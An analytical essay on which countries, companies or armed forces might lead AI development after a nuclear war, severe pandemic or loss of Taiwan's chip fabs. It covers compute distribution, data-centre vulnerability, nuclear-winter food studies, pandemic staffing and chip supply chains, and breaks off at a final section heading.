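# Which Countries, Companies or Militaries Would Lead AI Development After a Nuclear War or Severe Pandemic

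## The question and who leads AI today

A nuclear war or a severe pandemic would harm some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more than others. It could destroy one country's data centres and spare another's, stop the factories that make new chips, kill or scatter researchers, or leave a government too weak to protect any of them. The countries and companies that led before the catastrophe might then lose their place to a rival, to an armed force that took over what remained, or to a country that had stayed out of the war. Who leads afterwards would matter most if the catastrophe came before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, because the survivors would then be the ones to build it.

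"Leading" AI development involves three abilities that go together today but that a catastrophe could separate. The first is training the most capable models, which means running the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. The second is running the most copies of a model, which requires its weights and enough suitable hardware. The third is preventing others from doing either, by withholding chips, guarding weights or seizing data centres. American export controls are a peacetime example of this third ability. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research institute Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American designer Nvidia in 2026, and the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

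After a war, different groups could hold these abilities. A small neutral state with a few thousand processors and a downloaded model could run copies of it but would have no prospect of training a better one. An army that held the power stations could shut down a company's data centres without knowing how to use them.

### What a leader needs

The most visible input is compute, the processing power available for training and running models. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this from the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 units. These ratings are theoretical peaks, and two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in use because memory and software also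 matter.

The stock is the processors already installed, and the flow is the new ones made each year. The flow depends on chip factories, called fabs, and on several kinds of supplier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an AI processor needs a logic die from a leading-edge process, stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and advanced packaging to join them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

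Processors also need so much electricity that only a working grid or a large dedicated plant can supply it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. The chips use only about half of the power a data centre draws.

Unlike all of this, people can copy weights, so a model can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained if a copy exists elsewhere. The number of copies depends on the developer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. For other models, the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. This was the most common arrangement in 2025, covering 45 of that year's 95 notable models (models that Epoch selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation). Developers released 80 of the 95 without their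 training code. Someone who salvaged the weights of such a model could run it, but would still need people who knew how to make the next one.

Those researchers are also unevenly spread. The United States has the most, although Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. China leads in AI publications and citations, and it produced 41 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

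Building AI data centres depends on money from customers and investors. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own very large numbers of data centres and are known as hyperscalers. Their combined capital expenditures were $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). At all of them except Microsoft, that spending now exceeds cash from operations, so the build-out depends on outside capital and expected future customers. The developers who rent from them depend on customers even more directly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and revenue on that scale lets a developer sign for more compute to train and serve the models that earn it. A catastrophe that ruined the customers and froze credit would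 stop this cycle of revenue and investment even if every chip survived.

The remaining input is state capacity, which is a government's ability to tax, police, provide supplies and carry out decisions. AI companies rely on it, though they hardly notice in ordinary times. They need someone to keep fuel moving to power stations, guard the sites, feed the engineers, and enforce the contracts that let one company use another's machines.

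Shortages of these inputs would take effect at different speeds. A data centre stops within moments of losing power. It can run much longer without new chips, since AI hardware generally lasts several years, though specialists dispute how many. The effects of losing researchers or credit would take longer to appear than those of a power cut, but less time than those of a chip shortage. This ordering is an inference from how the inputs work, as nobody has observed an AI industry under such conditions.

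### Who has it now

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the same growth rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, it estimates that fewer were running at that date, about 12 million if installation takes two quarters or 16 million if it takes one.

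Growth has since slowed but remains very fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch estimates that the total stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of that year was less than twelve months old. A country's share of new chips therefore soon matters more than its share of old ones, as long as the fabs keep running. If they stop, the ranking will depend on how much working hardware each country has left.

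Most of this hardware is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's data on large clusters of processors, the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. A newer Epoch estimate, published in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production figures to trace chips to the country where they end up. It found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. A newsletter selling investment advice is a weak source for these figures, but Understanding AI, which also draws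 on Epoch, likewise describes the American share as above 70% and growing.

The Chinese figure is much less certain than the American one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because they include only systems that someone has verified and because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. What an analyst decides to count also changes the answer:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.
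- Smugglers brought in somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, by another Epoch estimate, with a median of 660,000. That would be roughly a third of all the compute China has.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the chips that Chinese users reach remotely and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

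ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made its estimate in two ways. One writer added up every channel of supply, and another worked backwards from what China's models would need for training and use. Their results agreed closely, though they claim confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The difference between 5% and 14% is mostly a difference between chips on Chinese soil and chips in foreign data centres. This matters in a war because, if China's links to the world broke, it would keep the chips at home but lose those abroad on the first day.

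The country where AI chips are located is not always the home country of the company that owns them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's users may also be elsewhere, since many supercomputers are available through the cloud. American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, regardless of location. The largest project outside the United States in Epoch's 2025 cluster data was a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build and run with several American partners. In peacetime, such a site adds to American strength. If a war left the American government unable to exert power abroad but spared the Gulf, the site might become an Emirati asset.

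Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that as of July 2026 a little over 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents. China had three of the top 60. One Huawei centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

By owner, the concentration is just as marked. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, some five million H100-equivalents, and so had several times as much as all Chinese companies together. Yet the owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day), rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch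 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five best-supplied developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
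| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, probably less than half of the compute then running. The rest served smaller developers and uses such as advertising and recommendation systems, image and video generation, and biology, so a government that commandeered processors after a catastrophe would find many outside the famous laboratories. Epoch notes that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A few per cent of that million would therefore be enough to train one such model, but nowhere near enough to match the frontier of 2026.

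Countries rank in much the same order by finished models, though the American lead is smaller. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and China's Alibaba with 11. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used in training. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without a partner, and universities made one. No military appears among the leading producers. A secret military model would not show up in such a database, but training it would require so many processors that it would be hard to hide from people who count chip sales. Armed forces matter here mainly because they might take over hardware and staff, and much less as developers.

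### How the question arose

In 2011, members of an online forum on rationality and the future of technology discussed whether preventing nuclear war would make a safe arrival of advanced AI more likely. One member listed ways a war might change the odds, including a shift of power towards people who had taken no part in it. Another thought this worth pursuing and wondered whether future technologies would then be more likely to come from Australia than from the major powers. Neither had an answer, and one said that reasoning productively about such effects seemed too difficult for the time being.

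Forecasters later took up a narrower question, how many years an invasion of Taiwan would delay transformative AI. Their critics replied that Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind TSMC. This debate left open who would be ahead when progress resumed. A handful of essays from 2025 and 2026 returned to that question. They compared the prospects of the United States and China, and discussed whether one leader or several would emerge and whether the survivors would take more care.

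No study directly estimates who would lead AI after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Any answer has to combine chip supply data, research on nuclear war and epidemics, and economic history, and the later steps in the reasoning rest on weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

The analysis starts with which cities, power grids, factories and people the catastrophe destroys. That damage determines whether anyone can still make advanced chips. If nobody can, the surviving processors and copied model weights determine what is possible for years. The next question is who possesses them, because hardware in one country may belong to a foreign company, and a weakened state may be unable to hold it. It also matters whether researchers die or move, and whether they take orders from a military, a civilian government or a company. These points need to be settled before comparing specific candidates,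 considering how many would stay in the race, and judging how cautiously they would run it.

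## What each kind of catastrophe would destroy

A nuclear war would destroy its targets within hours and, if burning cities sent up enough soot, ruin harvests for years. A severe pandemic would kill or disable people and leave machines intact but with too few staff to run them. A conventional war might spare almost everything except Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. These differences would determine who could still build AI afterwards, so four cases are treated separately below. The entries are judgements about the likely pattern, since the details would depend on the particular war or disease.

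| Case | Damage at the start | Damage over the following months | Likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Conventional war that stops Taiwan's fabs | Chip production, shipping, some data centres within range | Shortage of new leading-edge chips | Most installed processors, power grids and researchers |
| B. US-Russia nuclear exchange that spares China | American and Russian forces, perhaps cities, industry and grids | Hunger across the northern hemisphere if much soot rises | Chinese data centres, fabs and staff |
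| C. US-China nuclear exchange | The same in the two leading AI countries, and probably Taiwan's fabs | Hunger, and the end of most trade in electronics | Processors and researchers in other countries |
| D. Pandemic that kills many working-age people | Staff everywhere, including the people who know how to make repairs | Breakdowns, closed borders, failing supplies | Nearly all hardware, buildings and model weights |

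If every American data centre stopped in case B, China's share of the world's working AI compute would rise from about a tenth to more than a third. If both countries lost all their data centres in case C, the rest of the world would have less than a fifth of the present total. No attack would hit every site, so actual losses would be smaller.

### Conventional strikes on data centres

Case A needs the least guesswork, because armed forces attacked large data centres in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* in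 Tom's Hardware.

Besides the explosions, AWS's account, quoted in Fortune (2026), lists disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) reports that AWS expected repairs to take months. In September, AWS still could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had moved their operations to other regions.

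Ukrainian strikes on Russia that October probably did more harm to a national AI effort. Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) describes attacks between 8 and 18 October on three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company, and on sites of the bank Sberbank and the social network VK. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports that one Yandex site, at Sasovo, held tens of thousands of servers and two of the company's three supercomputers. The outlet is Ukrainian, and it says the full extent of the damage is unknown. The supercomputers used Nvidia A100 processors, which Russia has trouble replacing under sanctions. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, so attacks on a small part of a country can destroy much of its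 computing.

Mint's *Decoded* (2026) points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a data centre even when its servers are intact. Counting offline data centres would therefore overstate the permanent loss of processors. Anyone who restored power and cooling could run some of those servers again.

### Nuclear targets

The damage from a nuclear war depends on how many warheads the two sides use and where they aim them. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned, proposes four scenarios for future modelling: a single detonation, an exchange of 150 warheads between regional powers, a moderate strategic exchange of 400, and a large one of 2,000. According to the review, a country would be more likely to use around half of its arsenal than all of it. The review gives no probabilities for the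 four scenarios.

An attack on forces targets missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command posts. Destroying a silo usually takes an explosion at or near the ground, which throws up radioactive soil and can spread dangerous fallout hundreds of kilometres downwind. America's silos are mostly in farmland and prairie in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, where there is much less to burn than in a city. An attack on cities and industry uses higher explosions, which spread blast and fire over a wider area. It kills far more people immediately and produces most of the soot.

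The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an attack reduces a country's capabilities. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory agency of the US Congress, analyzed a hypothetical Soviet attack on American oil refineries with 80 warheads. It estimated that the attack would kill about five million people, roughly 2% of the population, and destroy nearly two-thirds of refining capacity. An AI industry is more concentrated than oil refining was, in both sites and specialists, so the gap between deaths and lost capacity could be greater.

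Most public studies of nuclear targets were written before the AI build-out, when there was little reason to consider data centres, but they still give some idea of which regions are exposed. *Plan A*, a simulation that Princeton University researchers released in 2019, includes a phase in which the United States and Russia each attack the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres, with five to ten warheads for each one. Phoenix, Dallas, Chicago, Columbus and San Jose are all among the 30 most populous US cities and have large groups of data centres in or near them.

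Some data centres are also close to military targets. Meta and Google have campuses at Papillion, Nebraska, a short drive from the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Microsoft has data centres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, beside a missile base. The world's largest concentration of data centres is in Northern Virginia, outside Washington. Its hub, Ashburn, is about 45 kilometres from the Pentagon, and a 100-kiloton airburst knocks down most houses only within about three kilometres. Such a bomb on the Pentagon would leave the Ashburn buildings standing but could easily cut off their electricity.

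Land and power are easier to get outside big cities, so many of the newest AI campuses are far from them. An attack aimed only at American nuclear forces might therefore leave most American AI hardware intact. We can only guess whether Russian or Chinese planners now list those campuses as military targets, but the campuses' growing military value gives planners a reason to list them.

### Grids and electronics

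A nuclear warhead that explodes a few hundred kilometres up causes no blast on the ground, but its electromagnetic pulse could affect a whole continent. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose from the air below, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a pulse across everything in the line of sight. The early part of the pulse lasts less than a microsecond and can burn out electronics through the cables attached to them. A slower part lasts from seconds to minutes, drives currents through long transmission lines and can overheat transformers.

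The real-world evidence is old. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out a few hundred street lamps in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometres away. Specialists disagree about what a similar burst would do to a modern grid. A congressional commission warned in 2008 of blackouts that could last months or longer. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute concluded in 2019 that a burst could black out a region of several states but would damage few large transformers. A data centre's power and cooling controls may be more exposed than processors in metal racks, though this is an inference from how the pulse travels.

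The disagreement about transformers matters because they are slow to replace. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes each, and manufacturers build them to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, put waiting times at 80 to 210 weeks. That was in peacetime, when factories and shipping were operating, and the United States imported most of its large transformers. After a war, buyers would also be competing with the operators of every other damaged grid. Backup generators could not power data centres for that long, since most sites typically keep only a few days' diesel.

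### Harvests after a nuclear war

Countries that no bomb hit could still lose most of their food. The main estimate of this danger, published in 2022, comes from three linked computer models. Researchers used a climate model to simulate six amounts of soot entering the upper atmosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a model of four staple crops, and the ocean changes into a model of fisheries. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that people had eaten all stored food in the first year and international food trade had stopped.

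Average temperatures over the world's cropland fell by up to 1.5°C with the least soot and by up to 14.8°C with the most. In the worst case, calories from the simulated crops dropped by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The table shows the change in each country's available food calories in the second year compared with 2010, if people ate half the grain that normally feeds livestock.

| Country | 5 million tonnes of soot | 16 million | 47 million | 150 million |
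|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −1% | −79% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −41% | −82% | −100% |
| Russia | +25% | −56% | −89% | −99% |
| France | +59% | +33% | +11% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | +31% | −13% | −72% | −94% |
| India | −1% | 0% | −18% | −65% |

The gains at the low end come from people eating animal feed, which the United States grows in large amounts. The figures leave out blast, fallout and wrecked infrastructure, so they apply only to countries that are not attacked and are most useful for China in case B. An untouched China would lose two-fifths of its food calories with 16 million tonnes of soot and four-fifths with 47 million tonnes. An untouched United States would lose almost none with 16 million tonnes. China could come through case B with every data centre intact and a government whose only urgent task was feeding people. Australia and New Zealand fare much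 better than most countries in the same simulations.

The worst scenario is a poor match for case B. It assumes that 4,400 warheads hit urban targets, some of them in China, Japan and western Europe. That is more than twice the number in the National Academies' largest scenario. The study's best-known figure, more than five billion deaths from hunger, comes from this scenario, in which another 360 million people are killed directly. A smaller war that spared Chinese cities should produce less soot, but how much less depends on the targets and on how completely the cities burned.

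Much of the hunger would come from the loss of trade. In the same models, 27 million tonnes of soot would leave enough food for everyone to survive if countries shared it evenly and households wasted none. Without trade, about 1.4 billion people would have no food by the end of the second year. Even with the normal harvests of 2010, ending international trade would leave roughly 5% of the world's population without enough food. Comparing countries by their own fields, fabs or transformer factories leaves out how much they buy from each other, which matters at least as much for AI as for food.

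The models don't account for a switch to hardier crops or for large-scale production of seaweed and other foods that need little sunlight, both of which could save lives. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the outcome worse. The researchers ran the climate simulation only once for each of the larger soot amounts.

### How much soot would rise

Studies disagree most about whether a nuclear war would send a great deal of soot into the upper atmosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that they largely agree that this much soot would cause severe cooling worldwide. Soot that stays low washes out with the rain in days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can remain for years.

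Whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter depends on how modern cities burn. If enough fuel is packed closely together, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which carries smoke very high. With less fuel, the fire spreads outwards in a line and its smoke stays lower. Rubble may burn differently from standing buildings, and the National Academies warn that historical city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated an exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach high altitude to cause a nuclear winter. University researchers replied that the simulation had used a suburb with too little to burn.

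Ross notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. He blames this divide partly on the laboratories' interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. He accepts that neither side has been politically neutral, and his own article appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms reduction. A scientist's employer is a reason to check a calculation carefully, but doesn't show whether it is right. The National Academies largely avoided ranking the rival studies and did no modelling of their own. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

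Until that dispute is settled, case B has two versions. If there is little soot, China keeps its industry and its food while its main rival is in ruins. If there is a lot, China faces a famine just when its relative position in AI is strongest. A confident prediction about which country would lead after a US-Russia war therefore depends on an assumption about the physics of city fires.

### Who keeps the machines running in a pandemic

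In case D all the hardware survives, and the question is how few people can keep it running. American government planners assumed in 2006 that up to 40% of workers might be absent during the worst weeks of a severe influenza pandemic, because they were ill, caring for others or afraid to come in. COVID-19 never tested that assumption across a whole economy. During the Omicron wave of January 2022, about 8.8 million Americans said in a Census Bureau survey that they were not working because they were ill with COVID-19 or caring for someone who was. They made up under 6% of the country's workers, and most of them later returned to work.

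The average absence rate is a poor guide to whether a power grid would keep running. A utility could lose a third of its office staff and still supply power, but it relies on a small number of control-room operators who need long training and certification. In 2020 New York's grid operator had some of them live in trailers beside their control rooms, isolated from everyone else, and American regulators allowed nuclear plants to schedule staff for up to 86 hours a week. Such measures protect a small healthy crew for weeks or months, but they cannot replace operators who have died. Repair work is also vulnerable, because utilities depend on teams from neighbouring regions after big storms, and in a pandemic those regions would be short of people too.

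Fabs coped surprisingly well with Covid lockdowns. The memory-chip maker YMTC kept operating through Wuhan's 2020 lockdown, and workers at several Shanghai chipmakers lived at their plants during the 2022 lockdown. The weak point was chip packaging. When Malaysia restricted work in 2021, its packaging plants slowed down and car makers on other continents cut production. A fab also needs specialist engineers from the companies that made its machines, and regular deliveries of gases and chemicals. It could probably run for some time with a reduced crew, but would struggle if it lost the few people who understood a particular process.

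A data centre needs the fewest people on site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 processors in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from suspected or confirmed hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, though someone still had to replace broken parts. If it still had electricity, a thinly staffed data centre would lose capacity gradually as parts failed, so its survival may depend more on the power company's workers than on its own.

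No operator has published a tested breaking point for any of these systems. The effects of COVID-19 were measured, but extrapolating from them to a disease that kills a large share of working-age people is guesswork. The main difference is that workers who die, unlike those who are temporarily absent, have to be replaced. Training a new grid operator or process engineer can take years, while the equipment keeps wearing out.

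### Why the date matters

The damage from losing people or machines also depends on how much of the research AI already does. As long as human researchers supply most of the ideas, a country that loses half its researchers is in serious trouble even if its data centres survive. Once AI systems do much of the research, the number of systems a country can run matters more, and that depends on compute.

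A simple model gives a sense of the change. Suppose that research output is proportional to Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where L is the number of researchers, C is the compute available and *a* is the weight of human work. Economists use the same form for factories. The weights here are only illustrative:

| Loss | Output when human work has a weight of 0.7 | Output when it has a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the researchers | 62% of the earlier level | 87% |
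| Half of the compute | 81% | 57% |

In this example, the pandemic does more damage than the destruction of data centres early on, but less later. The model leaves out the electricians, technicians and power-station crews who keep C from falling. Automating research would not replace these workers, so a country could lose much of its compute even in a late pandemic.

War may also be more likely at some stages of AI development than at others. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the period when AI begins to automate research, starts from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states still fight. One reason is that they cannot make binding promises. If one country is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it may sincerely promise not to abuse it, but its rival has no way to hold it to that promise. The rival may then prefer to attack while it still can. Secrecy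 adds to the danger because each government may misjudge how far ahead the other is. Rapid change also gives leaders less time to notice a mistake.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a similar risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Assuming the earlier technical steps had succeeded, the paper gives a 30% chance that war would derail progress towards AGI by 2043 and a 10% chance that a pandemic would. The war estimate includes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the odds of war to rise substantially as AGI approached, because a country such as Russia could see its exports, military power and standing at risk. These estimates were personal judgements, and many people disputed the forecast's low overall probability even then.

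A plausible reply to this argument is that a government that fears a rival's AI also fears the rival's nuclear weapons, and an attack meant to prevent defeat could bring immediate destruction. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that AI might reduce the danger by helping with arms inspections or negotiations, but predicts that the risks will grow before such tools are good enough and trusted. Nothing comparable has happened before, so the claim rests on theory.

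If the theory is right, rivals would have most reason to attack the country leading in AI, and its data centres would be the obvious targets. The attack would also tend to come late in the AI race, when losing compute does the most damage. A natural pandemic could arrive at any stage and would not single out the leader.

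## Chip production if Taiwan's factories stop

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips without damaging any American data centres. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips that AI uses, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). In case A, that production stops, and everyone has to rely on the processors they already own and whatever factories elsewhere can still make.

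### Why the chips come from Taiwan

Fabs are so expensive that few companies can afford to build them. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the weak points of chipmaking, puts the cost of a new fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and the cost of one TSMC was preparing in 2015 at more than $26 billion. The number of companies that could make the newest chips fell from about 20 in the early 2000s to five in the early 2010s. A company that makes more chips learns to make them with fewer defects, so its costs fall and it wins more orders. Nvidia and most other American chip designers own no leading-edge fabs and send their designs to TSMC.

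TSMC's engineers and suppliers are as hard to copy as its buildings. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, covering design, fabrication, packaging and testing. Many are near TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, and the foreign companies that build the machines keep engineers close to the fabs, so the best specialists can be on site the same day if something goes wrong. Nvidia's newest AI system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

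Some chips made abroad still depend on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, joins logic dies and stacks of memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects them. Workers then mount the assembly on a base and test it. Data centres can't use a logic die that hasn't been through this process.

Anthropic described its dependence on Taiwan when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It listed war, blockade, natural disasters and failures of electricity or water as threats to its chip supply, and said that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere "remain in early stages", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely a war is, but it is better evidence of the present shortage. Anthropic disclosed that TSMC has at times been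 unable to meet demand, leaving Anthropic without enough chips, which suggests that the industry has no spare capacity.

### What factories elsewhere can make

Several plants outside Taiwan can make advanced chips or soon will. The nanometre figures below are names for manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

| Site | What it makes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's GB300 | Running, but the AI chips go to Taiwan for packaging |
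| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona, third fab | Newer generations | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| TSMC, Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Production due in 2028 |
| Samsung, South Korea | Leading-edge logic and high-bandwidth memory | Running, but makes few of the leading AI processors |
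| Intel, United States | Leading-edge logic, mostly for its own products | Running, with its own advanced packaging |

TSMC gave the dates for Arizona's second fab and for Japan on its October results call, summarised in *整理包* (2026) by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for the third Arizona fab. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes older kinds of chip, and the one it is building with partners in Germany will too.

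TSMC's Arizona factory produced some of its first GB300 processors in July 2026, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona so that such chips no longer have to cross the Pacific twice. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Another American company, GlobalFoundries, expects to make interposers in volume in New York State from the first half of 2028. Its deal with TSMC does not cover attaching the dies and memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.

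If Taiwan's factories stopped before those plants opened, Arizona could keep making AI dies but would have no established way to package them. Intel might be able to package some of them after some redesign and testing.

TSMC has pledged $265 billion to its American expansion and planned to break ground on a fifth phase in Arizona on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but Taiwan's government called even a 40% shift of capacity impossible. TSMC's plans fit the Taiwanese view better. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from the October call that the company intends to build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad.

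### How production could stop

Some causes of a stoppage would be much easier to reverse than others. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its fab equipment working again within ten hours. A war could do damage that lasts far longer:

- A blockade could close the fabs without hitting them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. If the blockade ended quickly, most of the machines should still be usable.
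- Missiles could wreck the fabs without an invasion. They would not need to flatten the buildings, because dust in a clean room or damage to the power and gas systems would be enough to stop work.
- Taiwanese staff could disable the equipment so that an invader couldn't use it.
- Engineers could flee, be killed or refuse to work.
- Foreign companies could stop sending parts, materials and repair teams. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium.

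Events far from Taiwan can also disrupt the supplies that chip factories need. They need helium for their clean rooms, for example, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's helium, had to halt production during the 2026 war in Iran.

In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own fabs during an invasion. Doing so would destroy the centre of its economy, could damage morale, and would give the United States less reason to defend it. Threatening to do so would also do little to deter China, which wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons.

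They consider targeted sabotage more plausible. Workers could subtly damage photomasks, the patterned plates that transfer a design onto silicon, and the fault might be hard to find. An organised evacuation of key staff seems less likely, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance and get them out during an invasion.

### Why capture would probably fail

China would gain little by occupying the fabs unless skilled people kept working in them and supplies kept arriving from abroad. Yadav and Reason think the lithography machines might not run properly for even a day without someone managing them. ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China, and press reports in 2024 said it had told Dutch officials that it could disable machines in Taiwan remotely. Even with a loyal workforce and undamaged equipment, a captured fab would struggle to keep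 up with newer generations of chips.

Sanctions might weaken over time, however. Yadav and Reason doubt that other countries could sustain them effectively, since they would hurt everyone involved. An occupied Taiwan might then get some parts and materials again and make older chips in quantity, though the occupiers would still need to persuade its engineers to cooperate. The captured industry seems more likely to produce nothing for years and then partly recover than to give China quick control of the world's chip supply or to be permanently ruined.

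### How long rebuilding would take

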